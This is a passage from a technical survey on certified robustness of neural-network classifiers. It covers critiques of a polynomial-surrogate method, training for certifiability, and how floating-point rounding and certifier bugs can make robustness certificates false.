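1. Shift the coordinates so that the beat is at the origin, and evaluate the margin at 300 points, changing each of the four real coordinates by up to 0.05.
2. Fit a polynomial of degree 4 in the two complex variables x and y by least squares, with the constant and linear terms set to zero.
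3. Solve "polynomial = 0" for y near the origin. The Newton–Puiseux algorithm writes each solution, called a branch, as a series in powers of x that may be fractions. For x² = y³, for example, the branches are x = y^(3/2) and x = −y^(3/2).
4. Compare the sizes of the quadratic and quartic coefficients, c2 and c4, and take √(|c2|/|c4|) as the radius at which the decision surface starts to bend sharply.

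Migus removes the constant and linear terms to create a singular point, where several branches can meet, because the algorithm is designed for such points. But those terms contain most of the information about the radius. In the running example, the margin near (1, 1) is 3x1 + 4x2 − 6. It has only constant and linear terms, which give the exact radius of 0.2.

Without a constant term, the polynomial is zero at the beat, as if the beat were on the decision boundary. The condition that ĝ exceeds η(r) therefore fails at the centre of every ball, so the surrogate could not certify any radius even with a proven error limit.

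The removal also affects the number of branches. Migus reports exactly two branches at all 15 points analysed and takes this as confirmation that the decision surface has two sheets. A quadratic form in two complex variables splits into two linear factors, so a polynomial whose lowest terms are quadratic almost always has two branches through the origin. Nearly any network would therefore give the same count.

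The fit is poor. Migus compares the signs of the polynomial and the network's margin at new points around ten uncertain beats. The signs agree at 49% to 61.5% of the points, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between the polynomial and the margin ranges from 0.14 to 0.38. The root-mean-square error looks better, at 0.049 to 0.141, but margins near a decision boundary are small, so even a polynomial that always outputs zero can have a small error there.

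Part of the problem is that the polynomial contains x and y but not their complex conjugates. The margin is always real, but a polynomial of this kind can be real everywhere only if it is constant. In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, by contrast, the network itself is the polynomial, so the distance to its boundary is the exact radius.

Even a much better fit would not be enough to certify the network. In the disc of radius 1.3 around (0, 0) in the running example, 2 + x1 has the same sign as the network's margin on 98.7% of the area. The remaining 1.3% lies beyond the decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes.

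### Why the flip radii are estimates

Migus also searched for actual changes of prediction by moving up to 0.02 away from each point in the three directions in which the polynomial was steepest. The search found a change for eight of the ten beats. The table compares the predicted radii with the search results for two of these beats and for two points from an artificial dataset whose classes differ mainly in phase.

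| Point | Predicted radius | Smallest change of class found |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Heartbeat 0 | 0.006 | None up to 0.02 |
| Artificial point 4 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Artificial point 0 | 0.0035 | None up to 0.02 |

For heartbeat 1, the predicted radius is 14 times the size of a perturbation that changes the class, so it cannot be a certified radius. The ranking is also wrong, because in both pairs the class changed for the point with the larger predicted radius. The formula marks where one term of a branch overtakes another, which need not be where the prediction changes.

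Migus reports a median error of 0.00075 for the predicted radii, but the two predictions in the table that can be checked against a change of class are off by 0.013 and 0.011.

The search results are attacks, so they can only give an upper bound on the exact radius. For heartbeat 1, the radius is at most 0.001. For heartbeat 0, which Migus calls robust, the search shows only that there is no change up to 0.02 along three directions in a four-dimensional space. Those directions come from a polynomial that barely matches the network, so they may not be the ones where the network is vulnerable.

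The paper's main ECG result is better calibration: the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.087 to 0.034. Migus credits the Newton–Puiseux analysis, but the procedure described for the ECG network is ordinary temperature scaling, which divides both scores by one number fitted on validation data. This changes the confidence but not the predicted class, so every exact radius stays the same.

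Migus notes that the method's solver works reliably only for up to two complex variables, which rules out uncompressed recordings, and that activations made of several pieces can complicate the fit. Fitting a separate polynomial for each on/off pattern would help with the fit but would still not bound the error between the sampled points.

### Networks that use the modulus

The networks in these experiments are also outside the piecewise-linear class. Their activation, modReLU, changes the modulus |h| of a complex number h (its distance from zero) and keeps its direction:

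modReLU(h) = (|h| + b)·h/|h| if |h| + b > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Altunören (2026) points out in *Combinatorial Capacity of modReLU Complex Networks* that |h| is the square root of a sum of two squares in real coordinates, so modReLU is not piecewise linear or even piecewise polynomial. With b = −1, for example, modReLU maps 5 to 4 and 3 + 4i to 2.4 + 3.2i. An affine function would then map the midpoint, 4 + 2i, to 3.2 + 1.6i, but modReLU maps it to about 3.11 + 1.55i, even though all three inputs are in the "on" state.

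A positive b makes the output jump at h = 0. Migus starts b at 0.1 and adjusts it during training. At b = 0.1, moving h from slightly above zero to slightly below changes the output from about 0.1 to about −0.1. The network then has no finite Lipschitz constant, and no polynomial can reproduce the jump.

An activation that applies ReLU separately to the real and imaginary parts avoids both problems. Altunören notes that a network with such activations becomes an ordinary piecewise-linear network when each complex number is written as two real ones. The class scores would also have to be piecewise linear, as the real parts of the outputs are. Migus uses the modulus of each output as its score, and the modulus is not piecewise linear.

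If every b is zero or negative, the network can be certified soundly without a surrogate. In that case, neither modReLU nor taking a modulus increases the distance between two values, so the Lipschitz certificate from the previous section applies. The constant for the vector of scores is the product of the layer norms.

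## Training and pruning a network so that it can be certified

The share of inputs that a method can certify depends on the network as much as on the certifier. A network can resist strong attacks and still have almost no certified inputs. Training it differently can raise the certified share from almost nothing to more than half, but this usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

### Networks that resist attacks but cannot be certified

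Adversarial training attacks the network at every step and trains it to classify the perturbed inputs correctly. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, trained a convolutional network with 17 million parameters this way on CIFAR-10. It classified 89.6% of the test images correctly, and 74.1% under a strong attack with ℓ∞ radius 2/255. With 300 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN certified 0.2%. The true share of images classified both correctly and robustly could be anywhere between 0.2% and 74.1%.

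About 17% of this network's ReLUs were unstable. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points an attack finds, but nothing in the loss pushes region boundaries away from the data. Each unstable ReLU loosens the linear bounds and adds a case split for an exact solver.

Average ℓ2 radii measured by Croce and colleagues show the same gap. For a convolutional network that classifies digits, adversarial training raised the average perturbation size an attack needed from 1.03 to 1.67, but raised the proven radius only from 0.04 to 0.14. For a network with one hidden layer, it raised the size needed from 0.98 to 1.23 but lowered the proven radius from 0.34 to 0.25.

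### The maximum-margin regulariser

The smaller of d_B and d_D is a certified radius, so Croce and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss when either distance is small. For a training input x with true class y, the maximum-margin regulariser is

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d̄_D(x)/γ_D).

Here d̄_D is d_D computed with the true class y instead of the predicted class, so it is negative for a misclassified input. Without the negative sign, training would push such an input further into the wrong class. Each term is a hinge that shrinks as the distance grows and stays at zero once the distance reaches the target γ_B or γ_D.

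In the running example, suppose we measure ℓ2 distances and set both targets to 1. At (0, 0) with true class A, d_B is 0.707 and d̄_D is 2, so the penalty is 0.293 + 0. At (1, 1) with true class B, the penalty is 0.293 + 0.8. If the true class there were A, d̄_D would be −0.2 and the second term would rise to 1.2.

This version moves only the nearest hyperplane of each kind, and a network with 1,024 neurons has many others just behind it. Croce and colleagues therefore average over the k_B nearest region boundaries and the k_D nearest decision boundaries:

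kMMR(x) = (1/k_B) Σ max(0, 1 − d_B^i(x)/γ_B) + (1/k_D) Σ max(0, 1 − d̄_D^i(x)/γ_D),

where the first sum runs over i = 1, …, k_B, the second over i = 1, …, k_D, and the index i marks the i-th smallest distance. With k_B = 2, the first term at (0, 0) averages 0.293 and 0, which gives 0.146.

The training loss is cross-entropy plus λ times kMMR. During training, k_B fell from 10% to 2% of the hidden neurons. The best values of γ_B and γ_D were equal and usually 1.5 to 2 times the radius to be certified.

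The region term also helps other certifiers, because no ReLU can switch inside the ball if d_B exceeds the ball's radius. The decision-boundary term is not enough, as the earlier examples of training on d_D alone suggested. In all six of Croce and colleagues' comparisons, the proven ℓ2 radius was larger with both terms than with the decision-boundary term alone. For clothing images, it rose from 0.31 to 0.50 with one hidden layer and from 0.13 to 0.68 with ten.

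The attack results do not clearly show which version is more robust. On the clothing network with one hidden layer, the attack needed an average perturbation of 1.30 without the region term and 0.85 with it. The region term reliably makes robustness easier to prove, but it may have made this network less robust.

### Results on four image datasets

The table gives ℓ∞ results for convolutional networks, in percent. Each cell shows the error on unperturbed images, followed by a bracketed range that bounds the robust error, the share of images that the network misclassifies under at least one perturbation in the ball. Attacks and exact solving give the lower end of the range, and certificates give the upper end. The ranges come from the first 1,000 test images.

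| Training | Digits, 0.1 | Clothing, 0.1 | Traffic signs, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 (74.0–100) | 9.5 (96.0–100) | 7.1 (63.0–99.5) | 24.6 (91.0–100) |
| Adversarial | 0.8 (3.0–100) | 11.5 (21.5–73.0) | 6.8 (29.5–81.0) | 27.0 (52.5–88.5) |
| Regulariser | 1.7 (6.0–6.0) | 14.5 (33.2–33.6) | 13.3 (49.5–49.6) | 34.6 (57.5–61.0) |
| Regulariser and adversarial | 1.2 (3.6–3.6) | 14.5 (26.6–30.7) | 14.9 (38.3–38.4) | 35.4 (47.9–54.2) |
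| Wong and Kolter's bound | 1.3 (4.4–4.4) | 21.7 (32.4–32.4) | 15.6 (36.1–36.6) | 38.9 (46.6–48.0) |

The robust error of the adversarially trained digit network is known only to lie between 3% and 100%. With the regulariser added, it is known to be 3.6%, and the error on unperturbed images rises by 0.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, combining adversarial training with the regulariser raises the error on unperturbed images by 8 points compared with adversarial training alone and by 11 compared with ordinary training.

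Croce and colleagues also tested ℓ2 radii of 0.3 for digits and clothing, 0.2 for traffic signs and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Wong and Kolter's training did better at these radii on every dataset except traffic signs. The comparison gave their training an advantage, because the certifier used the same bound that the training optimises.

The regulariser also makes exact verification faster. On 1,000 digit images at radius 0.1, a mixed-integer solver limited to 120 seconds per image ran for almost 2,000 minutes on an ordinary network and settled about 1% of them. On regularised networks, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%.

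The earlier counts of exact radii showed that the single-region calculation is enough for over 99% of test images on the fully connected traffic-sign network, but for almost none on the convolutional networks, whose certificates come from other methods.

Liu and colleagues' regulariser keeps the hinge but measures the distance to their polyhedral envelope instead of to the region boundaries. On the same CIFAR-10 architecture and radius, their best version, which also used adversarial training, had a clean error of 26.7% and a certified error of 47.9%. It computed its linear bounds from interval-style limits that take little computation.

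### Training on interval bounds

Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss in the ball around each training input. An attack underestimates that loss. Certified training instead minimises an overestimate of it, computed by replacing the margin in the loss with a proven lower bound.

For a two-class network with margin g, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−g)). In the running example at (0, 0) with ε = 0.6, the margin is 2 at the centre, its true minimum is 1.4, and the interval bound is 0.6. The corresponding losses are 0.13, 0.22 and 0.44. Training on the loss from the interval bound can lower it by making the network more robust or by tightening its interval bounds.

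At the start of training, interval bounds can grow enormously from layer to layer. The original interval method therefore starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually. Meanwhile, it shifts the weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one:

κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · certified loss, with κ falling from 1 to 0.

The best current training methods for ℓ∞ use interval bounds, even though these are the loosest of the common bounds, partly because their looseness depends on the weights, which training can change. In Liu and colleagues' earlier comparison, interval bounds failed on only about 3 percentage points more images than an exact solver did when the digit network had been trained with interval bounds, compared with 58 points more when it had been trained with Wong and Kolter's bound.

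The other part is optimisation. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that losses based on linear bounds vary less smoothly with the weights, and that larger radii make the problem worse. CROWN's rule for the lower line shows one way this can happen. When the upper limit u of a ReLU passes |l|, the line's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a weight can change the bound abruptly, whereas interval limits change gradually.

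Liu and colleagues compared their regulariser with CROWN-IBP, which starts with linear bounds on the margin and moves to pure intervals during training. The better method depended on the radius. On digits, the exact robust error at radius 0.1 was 3.5% with the regulariser and 3.9% with CROWN-IBP, but at radius 0.4 it was 20.1% with the regulariser and 18.6% with CROWN-IBP. Most ReLUs are stable in a small ball, so linear bounds are accurate there, and this accuracy outweighs the difficulty of optimising them.

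Two newer methods train on losses that are not sound upper bounds on the worst-case loss. SABR runs an attack and computes interval bounds only on a small part of the perturbation region, a box around the point the attack finds. MTL-IBP minimizes α · certified loss + (1 − α) · adversarial loss.

In the running example, a SABR box of half the width might cover x1 from −0.6 to 0 and x2 from −0.3 to 0.3. The interval bound on this box is 1.4, which equals the true minimum over the whole square. But in general, the smaller box can miss the worst point. The certificates remain sound because a verifier checks the full ball after training.

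### Penalties on unstable ReLUs

A more direct approach is to penalise instability. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input over the perturbation ball, the product l·u is negative exactly when the ReLU is unstable, so penalising negative products pushes the ReLU towards staying on or off throughout the ball.

In the running example at ε = 0.6, the second pre-activation ranges from −2.2 to 0.2. Lowering its bias from −1 to −1.2 turns the ReLU off throughout the square. Before the change, the lower bound on the margin is 0.6 with interval bounds and 1.0 with linear bounds. After the change, both methods give 1.4, which is the true minimum margin.

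Kai Xiao and colleagues proposed a ReLU-stability loss in 2018. In the comparison by Croce and colleagues, it gave a certified error of 5.7% on handwritten digits at radius 0.1, compared with 3.6% for the maximum-margin regulariser with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, both methods gave a certified error of about 54%, but the stability loss had a higher clean error, 38.9% compared with 35.4%.

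Switching ReLUs off may explain some of the lost accuracy, because a ReLU that is off throughout the ball contributes nothing to the output there. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs each. An average of 875 were provably off throughout the ball after adversarial training, compared with 3,130 after training with Wong and Kolter's bound. Liu and colleagues found a related sign of over-regularisation on CIFAR-10. Their own method produced a network whose weights had a Euclidean norm of 95, compared with 18 for a network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound.

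### Linearity grafting

Linearity grafting, which Tianlong Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes unstable ReLUs instead of stabilising them. It replaces selected ReLUs with affine functions γz + ω, where z is the pre-activation, and then trains γ and ω with the rest of the network. An affine function needs no relaxation or case split. Pruning a neuron is the special case γ = ω = 0.

The result is a different network, and the certificates apply only to that network. In the running example, pruning the second ReLU leaves the margin 1 + h1, which is always at least 1. The pruned network therefore predicts A for every input, so it has no practical use even though its certified radius is infinite.

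The original method selects ReLUs that are often unstable and seem to matter little, whereas Han and Kim select influential ones. They score each neuron by multiplying the width of its pre-activation range by its largest absolute weight to a selected neuron in the next layer. In the running example at ε = 0.8, the second ReLU scores 3.2 × 4 = 12.8. Working backwards from the last hidden layer, they graft the highest-scoring 15% of neurons from among the 80% that are most often unstable. In the last hidden layer, they use instability alone.

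An optional slope loss is designed to push each remaining ReLU's upper line towards slope 0 or 1, the slopes of a stable ReLU. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Each cell gives the percentages of images classified correctly, classified correctly under attack, and certified. ConvHuge is the network with 17 million parameters. The results in the last row also use a penalty on large weights and pruning of small ones.

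| Method | CNN-B | ConvBig | ConvHuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.1 / 63.0 / 36.7 | 86.8 / 74.0 / 1.5 | 89.6 / 74.1 / 0.2 |
| Original grafting | 73.5 / 57.4 / 48.1 | 77.7 / 61.5 / 35.3 | 78.7 / 62.2 / 9.4 |
| Han and Kim | 73.2 / 57.2 / 51.6 | 74.3 / 58.3 / 46.2 | 79.6 / 62.6 / 32.3 |
| Han and Kim, with slope loss | 71.1 / 56.4 / 52.0 | 69.4 / 55.9 / 50.6 | 68.9 / 55.8 / 51.4 |

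For ConvHuge, the certified share rises from 0.2% to 51.4%, while accuracy falls by 21 points and accuracy under attack by 18. The network loses much of its apparent robustness to attack that no solver could prove. The method also does badly on digits at radius 0.1, where the version with slope loss certifies 81.8%, compared with 95.3% for the original method with a stability loss.

Han and Kim explain the gains through the local Lipschitz constant. They claim in one lemma that grafting unstable ReLUs with slopes of at most 1 never increases this constant, which is false in general. For example, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t and has constant 1, but replacing both ReLUs with the identity gives 2t, which has constant 2. The claim does hold for a looser bound that lets every ReLU's slope vary independently between 0 and 1, if the grafted slopes stay in that range.

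In their measurements on CNN-B, the constant fell from 66 after adversarial training to 16.6 after grafting with the slope loss. But grafting the neurons with the lowest scores instead of the highest gave almost the same result, with a constant of 17.5 and 51.7% of the 1,000 test images certified, compared with 52.0%. That is a difference of three images, so the scoring rule may matter less than the theory suggests.

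Certified training still certifies more inputs. On CNN-B, MTL-IBP certified 57.0% of inputs with an accuracy of 71.5%, while Han and Kim's method without the slope loss certified 51.6% with an accuracy of 73.2%. Training took 39 minutes with grafting and 183 minutes with MTL-IBP.

### How much accuracy certified training costs

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* gives the most careful comparison of current figures. In it, Kaulen and colleagues tuned four interval-based methods with the same search budget. The table shows one strong setting for each method, with accuracy followed by certified accuracy. All the networks use the same seven-layer convolutional design, and all radii are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

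| Method | Digits, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 98.5 / 94.0 | 71.4 / 55.5 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.9 / 93.3 | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 98.8 / 93.4 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.7 / 93.7 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

On digits, a radius of 0.3 reduces accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, SABR's accuracy falls by 27 points when the radius increases from 2/255 to 8/255, and at the larger radius it misclassifies 45% of unperturbed images. Its accuracy is about 8 points lower than that of the adversarially trained ConvHuge at 2/255 and 35 points lower at 8/255, though the two networks have different architectures.

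A user can also give up some accuracy for more certified accuracy at a fixed radius. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the MTL-IBP network has 3.3 points more certified accuracy than the SABR network but 2.3 points less accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts, the sets of settings where neither accuracy nor certified accuracy can be raised without lowering the other.

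Earlier papers usually reported a single setting for each method, so their rankings depended partly on which trade-off the researchers had chosen and how long they had tuned it. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark, reported 67.6% accuracy and 57.1% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The new search reached 76.3% and 60.9%. Newer methods are still clearly better at small radii, but at 8/255 all four methods reach about 35% certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled.

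The figures in the table are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of tuning on the test images, which they call clearly problematic. When they instead tuned on a separate fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the results were worse at 2/255 for every method and almost always worse at 8/255. Some of that drop may come from training on fewer images. Results also varied between repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, so smaller differences in the table mean little.

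Cutting the solver's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged, and for MTL-IBP at 2/255 it reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. Kaulen and colleagues recommend using certified training to produce networks that low-compute verifiers can handle, rather than extending time limits to certify a few more images.

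## Rounding errors and bugs in the certifier

Every certificate so far rests on a proof about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers use floating-point numbers with a fixed number of binary digits and round the result of almost every operation to fit. Single precision (32 bits) keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and half precision (16 bits) about three. Rounding can make a certificate false because the certifier may report too large a radius, or the deployed network may compute different class scores from those in the proof. Bugs can have the same effects. Radii in this section use the ℓ2 norm unless stated otherwise.

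### A stored radius that is slightly too large

The running example's exact radius at (0, 0) is 1.2. No binary floating-point number equals 1.2, so a program stores the nearest one available.

| Format | Nearest number to 1.2 | Rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 1.2002 | 1.1992 |
| Single precision | 1.20000005 | 1.19999993 |
| Double precision | 1.19999999999999996 | the same |

The stored certificate is true in double precision, because the nearest number to 1.2 is below 1.2, but false in single precision, because the nearest number is above it. For example, the point whose two inputs are the single-precision numbers closest to 0.72000003 and 0.96000004 lies exactly at the stored radius, and its margin is about −0.0000002, so the network predicts B there.

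Rounding down fixes this. The program should also certify only perturbations strictly smaller than the stored radius, which form an open ball. If the exact radius were 0.5, for example, the program could store it without rounding, but some perturbation of size exactly 0.5 would produce a tie, which counts as a change of prediction.

### Errors inside the forward pass

Neither precaution helps when the network's own calculation goes wrong. Suppose someone adds 10 million to the bias of the first hidden neuron and subtracts it again from the score of class A:

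h1 = ReLU(x1 + 10,000,001)
score of A = h1 − 9,999,999
score of B = 4·h2

In real arithmetic, the scores stay the same wherever x1 is at least −1. Where x1 is below −1, the new ReLU stays on and class A scores less than before, but no prediction within 1.2 of the origin changes, so the exact radius is still 1.2. But between about 8.4 and 16.8 million, single precision can represent only whole numbers. At (0.48, 1.04), the program rounds h1 from 10,000,001.48 to 10,000,001. Class A then scores 2 instead of 2.48, which puts it below class B's 2.08, and the prediction changes at a distance of only 1.15.

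The order of operations also matters because floating-point addition is not associative, as the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out. Suppose the program computes this network's margin as the single sum h1 − 9,999,999 − 4·h2. At (0.48, 0.96), where the true margin is 0.72, subtracting 9,999,999 first gives 0.24, while subtracting it last gives 0, a tie.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network's output in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the output the deployed program computes. They argue that practical soundness takes much more computation to achieve.

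### How often rounding produces a false certificate

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding errors can make even a complete verifier issue false certificates, using inputs found by a special search. *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) later found false certificates for unmodified test images.

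For linear classifiers, their attack moves straight towards the decision boundary and stops at the certified radius. It then tries thousands of neighbouring points, each a few floating-point steps away, until one changes the class without exceeding the radius. For the two neural-network verifiers, the attack follows the local affine model in small steps, updating the model as it goes, until the prediction changes. Jin and colleagues then asked the verifier to certify a radius equal to the size of that perturbation. The table shows how often they found a false certificate on handwritten digits.

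| Certificate | Classifier | False certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Distance formula | Linear, 45 pairs of digits | Up to 23.2% |
| β-CROWN | One hidden neuron | 2.6% |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden neurons, ordinary weights | 15.8% |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden neurons, positive hidden weights and biases | 60.8% |
| Randomised smoothing, 100 noisy copies | 100 hidden neurons | Up to 21.1% |
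| Randomised smoothing, 10,000 noisy copies | 100 hidden neurons | Up to 4.8% |

The violations can be extremely small. For one digit image, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925, and a perturbation of size 333.6087764918924 changed the class. On random linear classifiers, the attack's success rate levelled off near 50%, which is consistent with rounding making the radius too large about half the time.

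These figures use the perturbation's size as computed in floating point, which may be smaller than its true size. When Jin and colleagues required a proven upper limit on the size to be within the radius, the highest rate for the linear digit classifiers fell from 23.2% to 0.16%. They did not apply this stricter test to neural networks, so some of the violations found for networks may come from errors in measuring the perturbation rather than from the certifier.

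The smoothing results are also hard to interpret. The smoothed prediction for each perturbed image is an estimate from noisy copies, and the attack tries 1,000 perturbed images for every original. Sampling error alone could change some of those predictions, which may be why the rate falls as the number of copies rises.

The rounding error depends on the number of inputs and the size of the values, so subtracting one fixed constant from every radius would not work for all classifiers. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers whose computed radius is wrong by up to about 1,000, although this error is tiny relative to the radii, which exceed 10^16.

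Jin and colleagues' remedy is rounded interval arithmetic. The certifier replaces each number with an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation, and reports the lower end of the final interval. At (1, 1) in the running example, the exact radius is 1/5. Ordinary single-precision division gives 0.200000003, which is too large, while the lower end of the interval is 0.199999988. They prove that if a certificate is sound in real arithmetic, computing it this way never gives too large a radius. Their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded when the certifier used this method.

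The remedy corrects the certifier's arithmetic but not the network's. In the example with the large bias, the corrected certifier would report a radius just below 1.2, but the deployed program would still change its prediction at 1.15. Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that PyRAT uses rounded intervals, while α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum assume real arithmetic for both the certifier and the network. These were the top six tools in the 2025 competition.

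### Bugs, and a certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined code by Klas Leino and colleagues that certifies networks using a product of layer norms. They found four unsound steps:

- Power iteration, the method the code used to estimate a layer's norm, approaches the true value from below. The Lipschitz constant can therefore be too small and the certified radius too large.
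- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10^−9 to a vector's length before dividing by it. When the weights are small, this addition makes the estimated norm too small. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the estimate was almost 6% too low.
- If several classes tied for the highest score, the code excluded all of them from the comparison instead of only the predicted class. At (2, 0) in the running example, both classes score 4 and the exact radius is zero, but this code would certify every radius.
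- For weights around 10^−38, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the code certified every output at every radius.

The second bug is easy to exploit. Halving all the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves the network's output unchanged, but repeating this eventually makes the code's estimate far too small. Tobler and colleagues did this to an ordinary digit classifier. The code then certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images.

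Their own certifier replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Each step replaces the matrix with its transpose times the matrix, which squares the norm. After the last step, the method takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the norm of the final matrix. It then takes further square roots to undo the squaring. The table applies both methods to the first layer of the running example, whose norm is 1.6180.

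| Steps | Power iteration, starting from (1, 0) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4142 | 1.7321 |
| 1 | 1.6125 | 1.6266 |
| 2 | 1.6179 | 1.6181 |

Tobler and colleagues wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny confirms that whenever the program certifies an output, every input within the stated radius receives the same class. The program calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no uncontrolled rounding errors. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as axioms. It covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases and assumes that the network itself runs in real arithmetic.

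Computing the norms with exact fractions is slow. It took 17 minutes for a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The program does this only once per network, and certifying an output then takes about 8 milliseconds. The verified program certified 95.74% of the digit images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the earlier code, so the bugs hardly affect the certification rate for this network when nobody is exploiting them.

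### Extending the certificate to the deployed program

Murray shows that a network's rounding errors can make a Lipschitz certificate false, even though such certificates are usually well below the exact radius. A search near the decision boundaries of three image classifiers found inputs for which the verified certifier's claim was false when the network ran in floating point.

| Network's precision | Radii of the false certificates |
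|---|---|
| Half | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| Single | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| Double | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

The single- and double-precision radii are too small to matter in practice. At ordinary radii of 0.14 to 0.3, a search in single precision found no false certificates among the test images.

The result changes if an attacker can choose the weights. Murray added a bias of 1 to 4 million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer, much like the example above. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. At least 204 certificates were false for clothing images (2.5% of those certified) and at least 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%).

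A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem, because rounding makes the output jump. In the example with the large bias, the score of class A jumps from 2 to 3 as x1 passes 0.5, however small the step. Murray therefore keeps the real-arithmetic constant L and subtracts two error limits. If ĝ(x) is the margin that the program computes at the input, a radius ε is safe when

ĝ(x) − L·ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

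E_centre bounds the rounding error in the margin at the input, and E_ball bounds it everywhere in the ball. The certifier computes both layer by layer. It multiplies the previous layer's error bound by roughly the current layer's norm and adds a bound on the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the values and the number of terms in each sum. It also checks that no value becomes too large for the format.

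In the running example, L = 5.66 and a radius of 0.35 leave 0.02 of the margin at (0, 0). The two corrections add up to about 0.000004 in single precision, so the check succeeds. In half precision they add up to about 0.03, so it fails. With the bias of 10 million, they add up to about 21 in single precision, ten times the margin, and the check rightly fails.

The next table shows the percentage of test inputs certified in single precision, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in double precision and uses the measured values to tighten the error limits.

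| Data and radius | Real arithmetic | With corrections | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing, 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle collisions, 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes, 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes, 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because the corrections grow with the input's norm, which is 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 but only 35 times for the 62-class character data. The character network has the same architecture and loses only about one percentage point.

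Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate that the searches had found. It computes the CIFAR-10 norms in 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours by using double precision and tracking the rounding error. Correcting for this error loses no certificates in double precision, but in half precision the method certifies nothing. Its main competitor is GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. On four of five image classifiers, GPUPoly's single-precision mode certified at most 0.02% of the test images, even though it only had to cover an ℓ∞ box inside the ℓ2 ball.

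The proof assistant Rocq has checked Murray's theorems, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The theory covers activations that involve no rounding, such as ReLU, but not fused operations or specialised hardware routines.

### Quantised networks

Small devices often run quantised networks, which store weights, and often hidden values, as integers of 8 bits or fewer. Jin and colleagues note that verifiers designed for floating point may not work for such networks. Rounding only the weights produces a different piecewise-linear network, so the earlier methods apply directly. Rounding the hidden values makes the output change in steps.

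Suppose the running example rounds h1 and h2 to the nearest multiple of 0.25. At (0.8, 0.84), h1 falls from 1.8 to 1.75 and h2 rises from 0.64 to 0.75, which changes the margin from 0.24 to −0.25. The prediction therefore changes at a distance of 1.16, inside the original radius of 1.2.

Bounding the error, as with surrogates earlier, gives a sound radius. Quantisation changes each hidden value by at most 0.125, so it changes the margin by at most 0.125 × (1 + 4) = 0.625. The original network's margin stays above 0.625 for every perturbation smaller than 1.075, so all of these perturbations are safe for the quantised network.

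### A checklist for implementation

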